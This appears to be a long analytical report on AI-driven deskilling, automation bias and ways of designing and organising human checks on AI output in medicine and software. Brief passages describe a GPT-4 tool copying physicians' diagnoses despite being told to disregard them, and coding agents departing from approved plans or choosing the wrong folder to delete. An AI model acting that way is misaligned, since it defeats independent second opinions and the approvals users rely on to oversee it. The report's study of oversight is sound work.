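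The quiz had 14 questions on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio, and nobody could use AI to answer them. According to Anthropic, the group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Its statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so the loss is fairly well established but its size is uncertain. People who had worked without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience.

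The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The time limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI having made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Many were typos, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as leaving out the keyword that makes a program wait for a function's result, and the quiz tested those points. The explanation is plausible, though the researchers had not preregistered the comparison by question type.

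### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
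| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find faults or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These averages are weak evidence that AI does no harm to learners who ask it for explanations, because the groups contain between two and seven people and the participants chose their own way of working. Someone who already half understands asynchronous programming can ask a good conceptual question and fix the resulting errors alone, and would also do well in the quiz. A participant who is lost may keep pasting error messages into the chat because nothing else works. Anthropic accepts that the analysis does not show the patterns caused the scores.

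Larger experiments have found a similar split. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. These people had also chosen how to use the AI, so the same doubt applies.

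A fairer test is to assign the kind of help at random. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 programming learners to an ordinary assistant, a version barred from giving complete solutions, or a system with the same restriction that also let them run and debug code in a set exercise. The last group learned most, among both weaker and stronger students. The second group had the same restriction but learned less, so the restriction cannot explain all of the last group's advantage, and practice at running and fixing code may have mattered more. The paper tested its own system on groups of fewer than 20, so the result needs independent replication.

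Learners may not choose the help that teaches them most. Several people in Shen and Tamkin's AI group said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to Trio, and one admitted to getting lazy. In *Managing AI dependency*, Harlan, Ly and Tsai (2026) interviewed and surveyed students at the University of California, Berkeley. Some said they tried problems alone first or stayed on free subscriptions to avoid leaning on stronger models, which is encouraging, but the study did not test what the students could do.

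### Objections to the experiment

The quiz came minutes after the task, so the gap might have closed within a few days, either because the AI users caught up or because the others forgot what they had learned. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested this with 55 programming students. On a quiz about the work they had just submitted, those who had used AI averaged 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the averages were 39% and 52%, so the gap had not closed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a study by Barcaui in which people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. These results suggest that forgetting does not close the gap, but developers who keep using a library at work may still eventually learn it, with or without AI.

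The objection that the study used a single short task is stronger. Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that people who learn less per task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. His example is a programmer who learns 75% as much per task, the same as the ratio between the two quiz averages. To keep up, that programmer would have to do a third more tasks in the same time. Each task would then have to take 25% less time, but the AI group took only about 8% less.

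The real threshold is probably higher, because participants could answer some questions from what they already knew. Most had used asyncio, another Python library for asynchronous programming. If prior knowledge accounted for 30 percentage points of each group's score, the AI group gained 20 points from the task and the other group gained 37, so an AI user would need to do nearly twice as many tasks to learn as much. Coding agents may well make that possible on some projects. It is unknown whether many shallow encounters with a library produce the same understanding as a few deep ones, and Goedecke himself suspects that nothing fully replaces working through code by hand.

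Goedecke also noticed that about half the AI group had retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it. He calculates that AI users were 25% faster if the people who mostly retyped are excluded. This is a good reason not to cite the study as evidence that AI saves no time. It does not explain the AI group's low quiz scores, because people who retyped the code did about as badly as people who pasted it. Goedecke's complaint that GPT-4o was out of date also matters more for speed than for learning. A better model might have saved more time, but GPT-4o could already write both programs, and people who hand over the whole task would hardly learn more from a model that does it better.

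Many programmers now use agents, which Shen and Tamkin expect to reduce learning further. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent, and half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples. The agent users produced more accurate websites in less time, but did much worse (by more than 0.8 standard deviations) on questions about how their own code worked.

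All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the restricted chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent users did worse. The adjusted result should be interpreted cautiously, because the better code came from using the agent, and in real work the programmer keeps it. The students knew that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it. The study measured how well they understood one program, which is not the same as learning a skill they can use elsewhere, and it had no group without AI. Still, it doesn't suggest that Shen and Tamkin's finding is too pessimistic now that programmers have switched to agents.

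Another doubt is that Shen and Tamkin's participants may have had little reason to learn Trio, since they earned a flat $150 and had no use for it afterwards. School pupils with an exam ahead have more reason to learn. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 secondary school pupils practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it.

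Results for complete beginners at programming are more mixed. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which novices with a code generator did better on their exercises but showed no higher learning gains. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported superficial learning from over-reliance. This count weights weak and strong studies equally and does not measure how much learning the students lost.

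### Medical students and residents

Medical studies more often measure how well trainees perform with AI than what they can do afterwards. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 preclinical second-year students a lecture on AI's limits and then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who started out weakest gained most.

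Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose answers stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell good influence from bad. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because anyone who has just changed a ranking after reading the AI's advice will naturally call it influential. The 26 answers that got worse are stronger evidence. But the students did not work on a new case without the chatbot, so the exercise does not show whether they learned anything, correct or incorrect.

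In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, by contrast, students with a language model diagnosed better than either students alone or the model alone, so they evidently contributed something of their own, but this study too measured performance with help.

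The study of radiology residents that Oettl and colleagues cited as a case of up-skilling has the same limitation. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents score the severity of COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with the AI's score available at the press of a button and 50 with it always on display. Residents who just copied an AI that scores more accurately than the average radiologist would make fewer errors and agree more closely with each other. Savardi and colleagues did not retest the residents without the AI, so the study does not show that their own skill improved.

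When supervising the software, the residents seem to have resisted its gross mistakes but followed its moderate ones. On the scale of 0 to 18, experts considered an error of up to two points acceptable. The residents' errors grew with the software's when it was wrong by slightly more than that, but mostly stopped growing when it was wrong by more than three points.

Testing trainees before and after practice, and then again with the software on, separates learning from assistance. *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* did this with 26 doctors who judged whether thyroid lumps were cancerous. Their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2% after they studied 3,000 practice cases. With AI assistance, their accuracy was 75.8%. Without the middle test, the whole gain of 7.8 percentage points could have been mistaken for learning, although more than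 half of it depended on the software.

Studies that used AI as part of the training provide better evidence that it can teach. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes one by Cheng and colleagues in which medical students became significantly better at finding hip fractures after AI-supported training on 100 X-rays. The weakest students improved most. A similar trial with only 15 chest X-rays and less accurate software found no significant benefit.

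*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. These averages are rough because each group had only about four people. They reflect learning only if the residents took the final test without the software.

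In the exercise by Hayden and colleagues, the chatbot contributed to the answers that the researchers scored, whereas in the hip-fracture study the AI helped with practice cases and the researchers looked for improvement after the training. The same software can serve both purposes. Residents can use its severity score as feedback if they commit to their own score first, rather than reading the answer off the screen. Most of the residents in Savardi and colleagues' study said they opened the software mainly to get feedback, and they preferred to see its score after forming their own.

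Trainees learn the right thing from feedback only if it is correct. Teachers already know the diagnosis in practice cases and can remove any that the AI gets wrong. Nobody yet knows the diagnosis for a new patient, so a trainee who changes a sound judgement to match the AI's mistake risks mis-skilling, or learning the error.

### Skills that learners may not need

Failing to gain a skill matters less if future professionals can do without it. Appiah notes that navigators gave up the sextant, and Chehade that younger surgeons manage without open surgery. Learning an obsolete skill also takes time away from learning a useful one. Goedecke adds that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn, so an engineer who avoids AI to learn may be worse at the job.

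Shen and Tamkin accept part of this. They left code-writing questions out of the quiz, partly because a programmer can fix a syntax mistake with a quick search or a question to an AI. Syntax is a good candidate for a skill to give up because code that breaks the language's rules usually won't run, so the programmer learns of the failure at once, without needing any expertise.

Other skills are needed when the tool is wrong and nothing draws attention to the error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied residents reading breast images alongside an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was wrong but residents classified the image correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents who had never learned to read the images would not even have had their own reading to compare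 with the estimate.

It is harder to say how much learners still need to practise debugging. AI tools can now find many of the bugs in their own code, as the agents did when Sumner translated Bun, so programmers will need to do less routine debugging. But finding the bugs these tools miss takes more understanding than fixing a typo, and beginners who don't practise on easy bugs may never be ready to find them.

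The tool may also be unavailable. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people's performance dropped when researchers took the assistant away. In one of the experiments, on fractions, they had seen the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, so they had a chance to learn. Such a loss matters more for a physician with a deteriorating patient than for a developer, who can usually put off a task until the service is back.

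Some skills may be worth keeping in only a few people, as Appiah suggested for celestial navigation. An organisation facing deskilling can choose those few from people who already have the skill. If learners never gain the skill (never-skilling), the organisation has to train experts, and the routine cases beginners used to learn on are the ones AI is most likely to have taken over. Today's experienced radiologists and programmers mostly learned before these tools existed, so a shortage of experts would not appear until they retire.

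## Designing tools so that users check them

Professionals' expertise protects against an AI's errors only if they use that expertise to check the output. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Designers have therefore tried changing the tool, for example by flagging doubtful answers or making users decide before they see the AI's advice.

A design that makes users more suspicious of everything will stop more errors, but it will also make them reject more good advice. A fair test therefore has to count the good advice users reject and the time the design takes, as well as the errors it stops.

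### Warning signals

A warning signal shows users which answers deserve more of their limited attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a sequel to their trial with planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each assessed six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark (a standard set of test cases), and a percentage rating and a traffic light for each case.

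The physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, errors in half the vignettes lowered scores by 14 points, so the signals may recover about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

The percentage rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A low rating from one model could be enough to turn the light red. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 80%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would give an average of 75%.

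The signal fails when all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a misconception common in that text may appear in all of them. If ChatGPT is wrong in ten cases and the other models fully agree with it in six, physicians would see a green light on six wrong answers and might check them less carefully than if there were no light.

The trial probably understates this problem. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. They are more likely to share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. A harder test would use only those mistakes.

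It is also unclear which part of the signal helped, because every physician in the treatment group saw both the accuracy notice and the traffic light. The notice alone might have made physicians more careful by reminding them that ChatGPT is fallible. If so, a hospital could get the benefit without running three extra models on every case. Testing the notice and the traffic light on separate groups would settle this.

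A coloured light takes almost no time to read, so the main drawback is likely to be that physicians reject good advice because the light is red. The 7.6-point gain already includes any such losses, since it combines the vignettes with right and wrong advice. But half the recommendations in the trial were wrong. In ordinary use most would be right, so false warnings would make up a much larger share of all warnings. Physicians may also stop noticing the orange light if it appears on most cases, as endoscopists did with frequent false alerts.

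Qazi and colleagues dated their analysis plan about three weeks before the trial began, which makes it less likely that they chose the most favorable comparison afterwards. The registration lists 50 participants, but the results include 72. Recruiting more people is a problem only if researchers look at early results before deciding to.

### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to let users judge an AI's reasoning as well as its conclusion. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. About half saw only the AI's predictions.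 The others also saw heat maps laid over the X-rays to show which areas the model was using (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

A reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps reduced that loss only to 9.1 points. The confidence interval for the heat maps' benefit with the biased model runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they could have removed more than half of the harm or slightly increased it.

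Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not how the model interpreted it. If an AI meant to help diagnose pneumonia highlights a patch of lung, the clinician still has to examine that patch to decide whether it shows the disease.

This fits evidence from outside medicine cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026). In five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An AI that reports dangerously high potassium in a patient can link to the laboratory result, which takes seconds to check. Giving a physician a quick way to check the reading of an ambiguous scan is much harder. Even a quick check can mislead, as happened when CORA cited a passage that looked relevant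 but did not support the answer.

Adding a heat map, which shows the parts of an image that influenced an AI's prediction, does not necessarily make experts more accurate than giving them the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

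Language models can explain their answers in words, which gives a reader more to examine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses followed when the explanation was also wrong |
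|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses ranked by likelihood | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists recognising GPT-4's errors better, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They were somewhat more likely to follow correct diagnoses, and GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong.

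The ranked lists are more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a physician who sees five named possibilities may stop looking for a sixth. But GPT-4's top choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, and these were not necessarily the cases in which the other outputs were wrong, so some of its mistakes may have been harder to spot.

Explanations can also persuade without informing. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. The step-by-step reasoning also takes about half a minute longer to read per case, because it averaged 189 words, against 63 for the plain output. The extra time is worthwhile if the reasoning helps physicians use good advice, but this evidence suggests it does little to help them reject bad advice.

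### Whose opinion comes first

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgement towards the first opinion they encounter. A physician who reads "pulmonary embolism" before studying a case may look mainly for signs of a blood clot and give less weight to everything else. An obvious remedy is to have physicians form their own opinion before they see the AI's.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared physicians who saw an AI's opinion first with physicians who wrote their own answers first. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first pasted their answers and the vignette into the tool, and could revise their answers after reading the AI's response. The tool could also compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

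Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it after writing their own answers. This difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16). They also spent about a minute less on each case, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

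These results seem to favour letting the AI go first, but they do not show that anchoring is harmless. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so physicians who moved towards its opinion would usually benefit. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their scores do not measure how often physicians in each group caught a mistake. The better order may depend on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

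The physician's diagnoses also anchored the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI was given them first, but only 3% of the time when it was not. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers. Such anchoring defeats the purpose of a second opinion, because a physician with a wrong diagnosis may take a matching list as independent confirmation.

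A simple technical solution to this problem is for the tool to produce its opinion from the case alone and keep it hidden until the physician has answered. The physician still has to spend time writing an answer, but the AI can't copy it.

Patients may also prefer that physicians assess a case themselves before using AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of consultations were averse to physicians using AI for diagnosis, but not when the physician had made an independent assessment first. This preference is a reason to consider the design, but it does not show whether physicians catch more errors that way.

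### Forcing users to think

Asking users to decide before they see the AI's advice is one cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes users think about the case instead of quickly accepting the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

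Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs made people choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined their results.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with an immediate explanation | AI with a forcing design |
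|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Participants with a forcing design were still much less likely to be right on these questions than people without AI. Overall, they were no more accurate than people who saw the explanation at once, which suggests that they missed some good advice. The averages in the table imply that they did about five percentage points worse than that group when the AI was right and 19 points better when it was wrong. At those rates, forcing would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five. This threshold is rough because it rests on small differences between rounded averages. It also counts all errors equally, although one dangerous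 error can matter more than several harmless ones.

The more people disliked a design or found it difficult, the less they tended to over-rely on the AI. But professionals may switch off a feature that annoys them. A 30-second delay would also take ten minutes a day from a physician who consults the AI 20 times.

The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. The people most inclined to accept advice without thinking may therefore benefit least.

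Newer tests on professionals have been discouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's classification and decided whether to change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

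Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% as the AI got worse. In the last ten recordings, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer was a caught error. Participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's caught 52% of these errors, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. The reported spread of scores implies a confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for this gap, so it is not good evidence that committing first does harm. But it gives no sign of the benefit the researchers expected.

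Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer stayed about as accurate in their initial answers throughout, so they had not become worse at recognising heart sounds. They gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, and only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

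Deferring to the AI made some sense given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI will be right in about six cases out of seven. The mistake was to keep relying on the 96% figure after the AI had started to fail. The benchmark notice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues carries a similar risk, since an accuracy figure can make people trust a tool too much when it meets unfamiliar cases or stops working properly.

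Real malfunctions may be less extreme than an AI that ends up always wrong, and the participants had only a recording and a few details about each patient. Still, *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment that supports the same conclusion. In that experiment, 373 participants worked on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. The designs worked especially poorly for people with a low need for cognition.

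Making people commit to an answer may still be worthwhile. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve diagnostic skill, because physicians keep practising unaided. Their experiment did not test this, and doing so would take months or years.

### Marking doubtful lines of code

A programmer who receives 50 lines of generated code would save time by knowing which three to check. Language models seem to produce this information already. They write code in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each token they might write next, so a tool can highlight the tokens that had a low probability.

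In a 2023 experiment with 30 programmers, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that this kind of highlighting gave no benefit over having no highlights. A third version highlighted the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would edit. Programmers preferred these highlights, finished faster with them, and made more targeted edits.

The model's own probability is a poor guide because it measures how predictable a token is, not whether the code does what the programmer wants. When naming a variable, the model might give "total", "sum" and "amount" about 30% each. The tool would highlight whichever name the model chose, although all three work equally well. Now suppose a programmer asks for a calculation that leaves out the last item in a list. If nearly all the similar programs the model has learned from include the last item, the model may include it too and give that code a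 probability of 98%. The tool would not highlight that line, although it is the only one that needs editing.

Predicting edits is closer to what a programmer needs, but people also change code for reasons of taste, and they can edit only the faults they notice. A system that learns from past edits may therefore highlight the mistakes programmers already catch and miss the ones they usually overlook. Faster work and more targeted edits also do not show that programmers catch a larger share of errors. Any highlighting may lead programmers to read the unmarked lines less carefully, as mammogram readers may have done when the software placed no marks.

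### Many approval prompts or one plan

Coding agents usually let users intervene in two ways, by reviewing a plan before the agent starts or by answering a permission request before each risky action. In Anthropic's figures, users rejected plans far more often than permission requests.

People will probably check a plan more carefully than a series of separate permission requests. If an agent asks for permission 60 times and each request takes five seconds to read, the user spends five minutes on checks that almost never find anything and interrupts other work 60 times. In that time, they could read one plan closely. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which helps because a single command may look reasonable even when the agent has misunderstood the whole task.

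Users cannot tell everything an agent will do from its plan. "Delete old log files" is a sensible step, but the user can only see that the agent has chosen the wrong folder when the command appears. The agent may also depart from the plan. It seems best for users to review the plan closely and for the tool to prompt them only before actions that are hard to undo or that the plan did not mention. With three prompts in a session instead of 60, users would have less reason to approve them out of habit.

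Users can accept a plausible plan uncritically too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tried to prevent this among 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan. A second group had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

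Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds may have been no better or even worse. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so users' opinions were again a poor guide to which design worked.

The same approach could work for code. An agent's plan to merge duplicate customer records may rest on the assumption that two records with the same email address belong to the same person. A programmer who has to name that assumption may remember that married couples sometimes share an email address. But many assumptions in software appear only in the existing code, and a question about the plan will not help a programmer who does not know about them.

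The rejection rates for plans and prompts don't show which kind of review stops more harmful actions. To compare them directly, researchers would have to plant the same harmful action in a plan for some users and in an approval prompt for others, then count how many people in each group stopped it. They would also have to record how much harmless work each group rejected, and run the study long enough to see whether people start approving plans out of habit too.

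## Organising supervision in hospitals and software teams

Even with a well-designed tool, hospitals and software companies have to decide who checks the output, how much time they get and what to do when the tool is unavailable. They also have to find out whether the checking works, because a signature on a report or an approval on a code change doesn't show how many errors the checker would have caught.

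### When a human check is worth having

The number of errors that get past a check depends on three things:

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 10% of them are wrong, and the staff checking them catch 80% of the errors. The organisation then switches to a tool that is wrong only 4% of the time. The staff now rarely see a mistake, and they catch only 30% of the errors.

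| | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better tool, less careful staff | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| Better tool, break-even point | 40 | 50% | 20 |

More errors get through with the better tool. To do as well as before, staff would have to catch at least 50% of its errors. If the tool were wrong only 2% of the time, 20 errors would get through with no checking at all. A sufficiently accurate tool can therefore make up for any amount of complacency.

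Checking the better tool's output still stops 12 errors, so it may still be worth doing. If each output takes two minutes to check, 1,000 outputs take about 33 hours. With the old tool, checkers stopped 80 errors in that time, or one every 25 minutes. With the better tool, they stop one every 2 hours and 47 minutes. That is a good use of time for catching wrong chemotherapy doses, but not for catching spelling mistakes in an internal memo. In practice, people who catch fewer errors probably also spend less time looking. The organisation should also subtract any correct outputs that the checkers spoil from the errors they stop.

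Errors differ in severity, which can reverse the comparison between the tools. Suppose one serious error does as much harm as 50 minor ones, and 10 of the old tool's 100 errors are serious. If staff catch 80%, they miss 18 minor errors and 2 serious ones, which together do as much harm as 118 minor errors. If only 2 of the better tool's 40 errors are serious and staff catch 30%, the missed errors do as much harm as about 97 minor ones, so the better tool does less harm even though staff miss more errors. But if the improvement removed only minor errors, all 10 serious ones remain, and staff miss 7 of them. The harm is then equivalent to 371 minor errors, about three times as much as with the old tool. Organisations therefore need to measure the catch rate for serious errors separately.

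Many organisations combine a person with an automatic check, such as a test suite or a program that looks for drug interactions. Suppose the check stops 80 of 100 errors, and a person alone would stop 50. If the two fail independently, the person catches half of the remaining 20, and 10 get through. But if the person can catch only errors that the check also catches, all 20 get through. If the person's 50 include all 20 that the check misses, none get through. The useful figure is the share of errors missed by the check that the person catches. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, that share was 39%.

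### Measuring vigilance with seeded errors

An organisation can calculate how many errors its checkers miss only if it knows their catch rate. Ordinary records don't contain that rate because nobody writes down the errors they overlooked. The organisation can measure it by deliberately placing known faults, called seeded errors, in the work and recording whether the checkers stop them.

Airport security has the most established system. Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it as a way to measure how well screeners detect threats. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea back to suggestions about radar operators and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. Maguire and Dunn evaluated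 threat image projection for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically, a situation close to that of a radiologist working with CADe.

The number of seeded errors needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a department catches 50% of 96 seeded errors, the margin of error is 10 percentage points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. Halving that margin requires about 384 seeded errors, four times as many. Detecting a decline is harder because both measurements are uncertain. If the department tests 96 seeded errors in January and another 96 in July, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so a fall from 50% to 40% could easily be due to chance.

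A large department could collect 96 results within a few weeks, without reviewers having to search thousands of answers for real mistakes. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so showing 96 errors to four people is less informative about the whole department than showing two errors to each of 48 people.

Seeded errors can also give a rough idea of how many real faults remain. If code reviewers find 48 of 96 seeded faults and 30 real ones, they have probably found about half of the real faults, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. This estimate works only if real and seeded faults are equally hard to find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some projected threats look artificial, which may undermine the test. A screener who spots a projected bomb because its edges look wrong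 might have missed a real one.

A hospital testing how well its staff catch AI errors could reuse mistakes that its AI tool has made before, so that the errors don't look artificial. But the hospital knows only about the mistakes that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to spot, so the measured catch rate would be too high. A mixture of old mistakes and new ones written by specialists would be better. The test should also include correct outputs, because a checker who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate.

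#### Removing the faults

A seeded error must never reach a patient or a customer. At an airport, the machine immediately identifies any threat it has projected. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the machine displays a message when the screener finds or misses a projected threat. If the screener raises an alarm when no threat was projected, the machine displays a message about that too, so the screener knows to treat the alarm as real.

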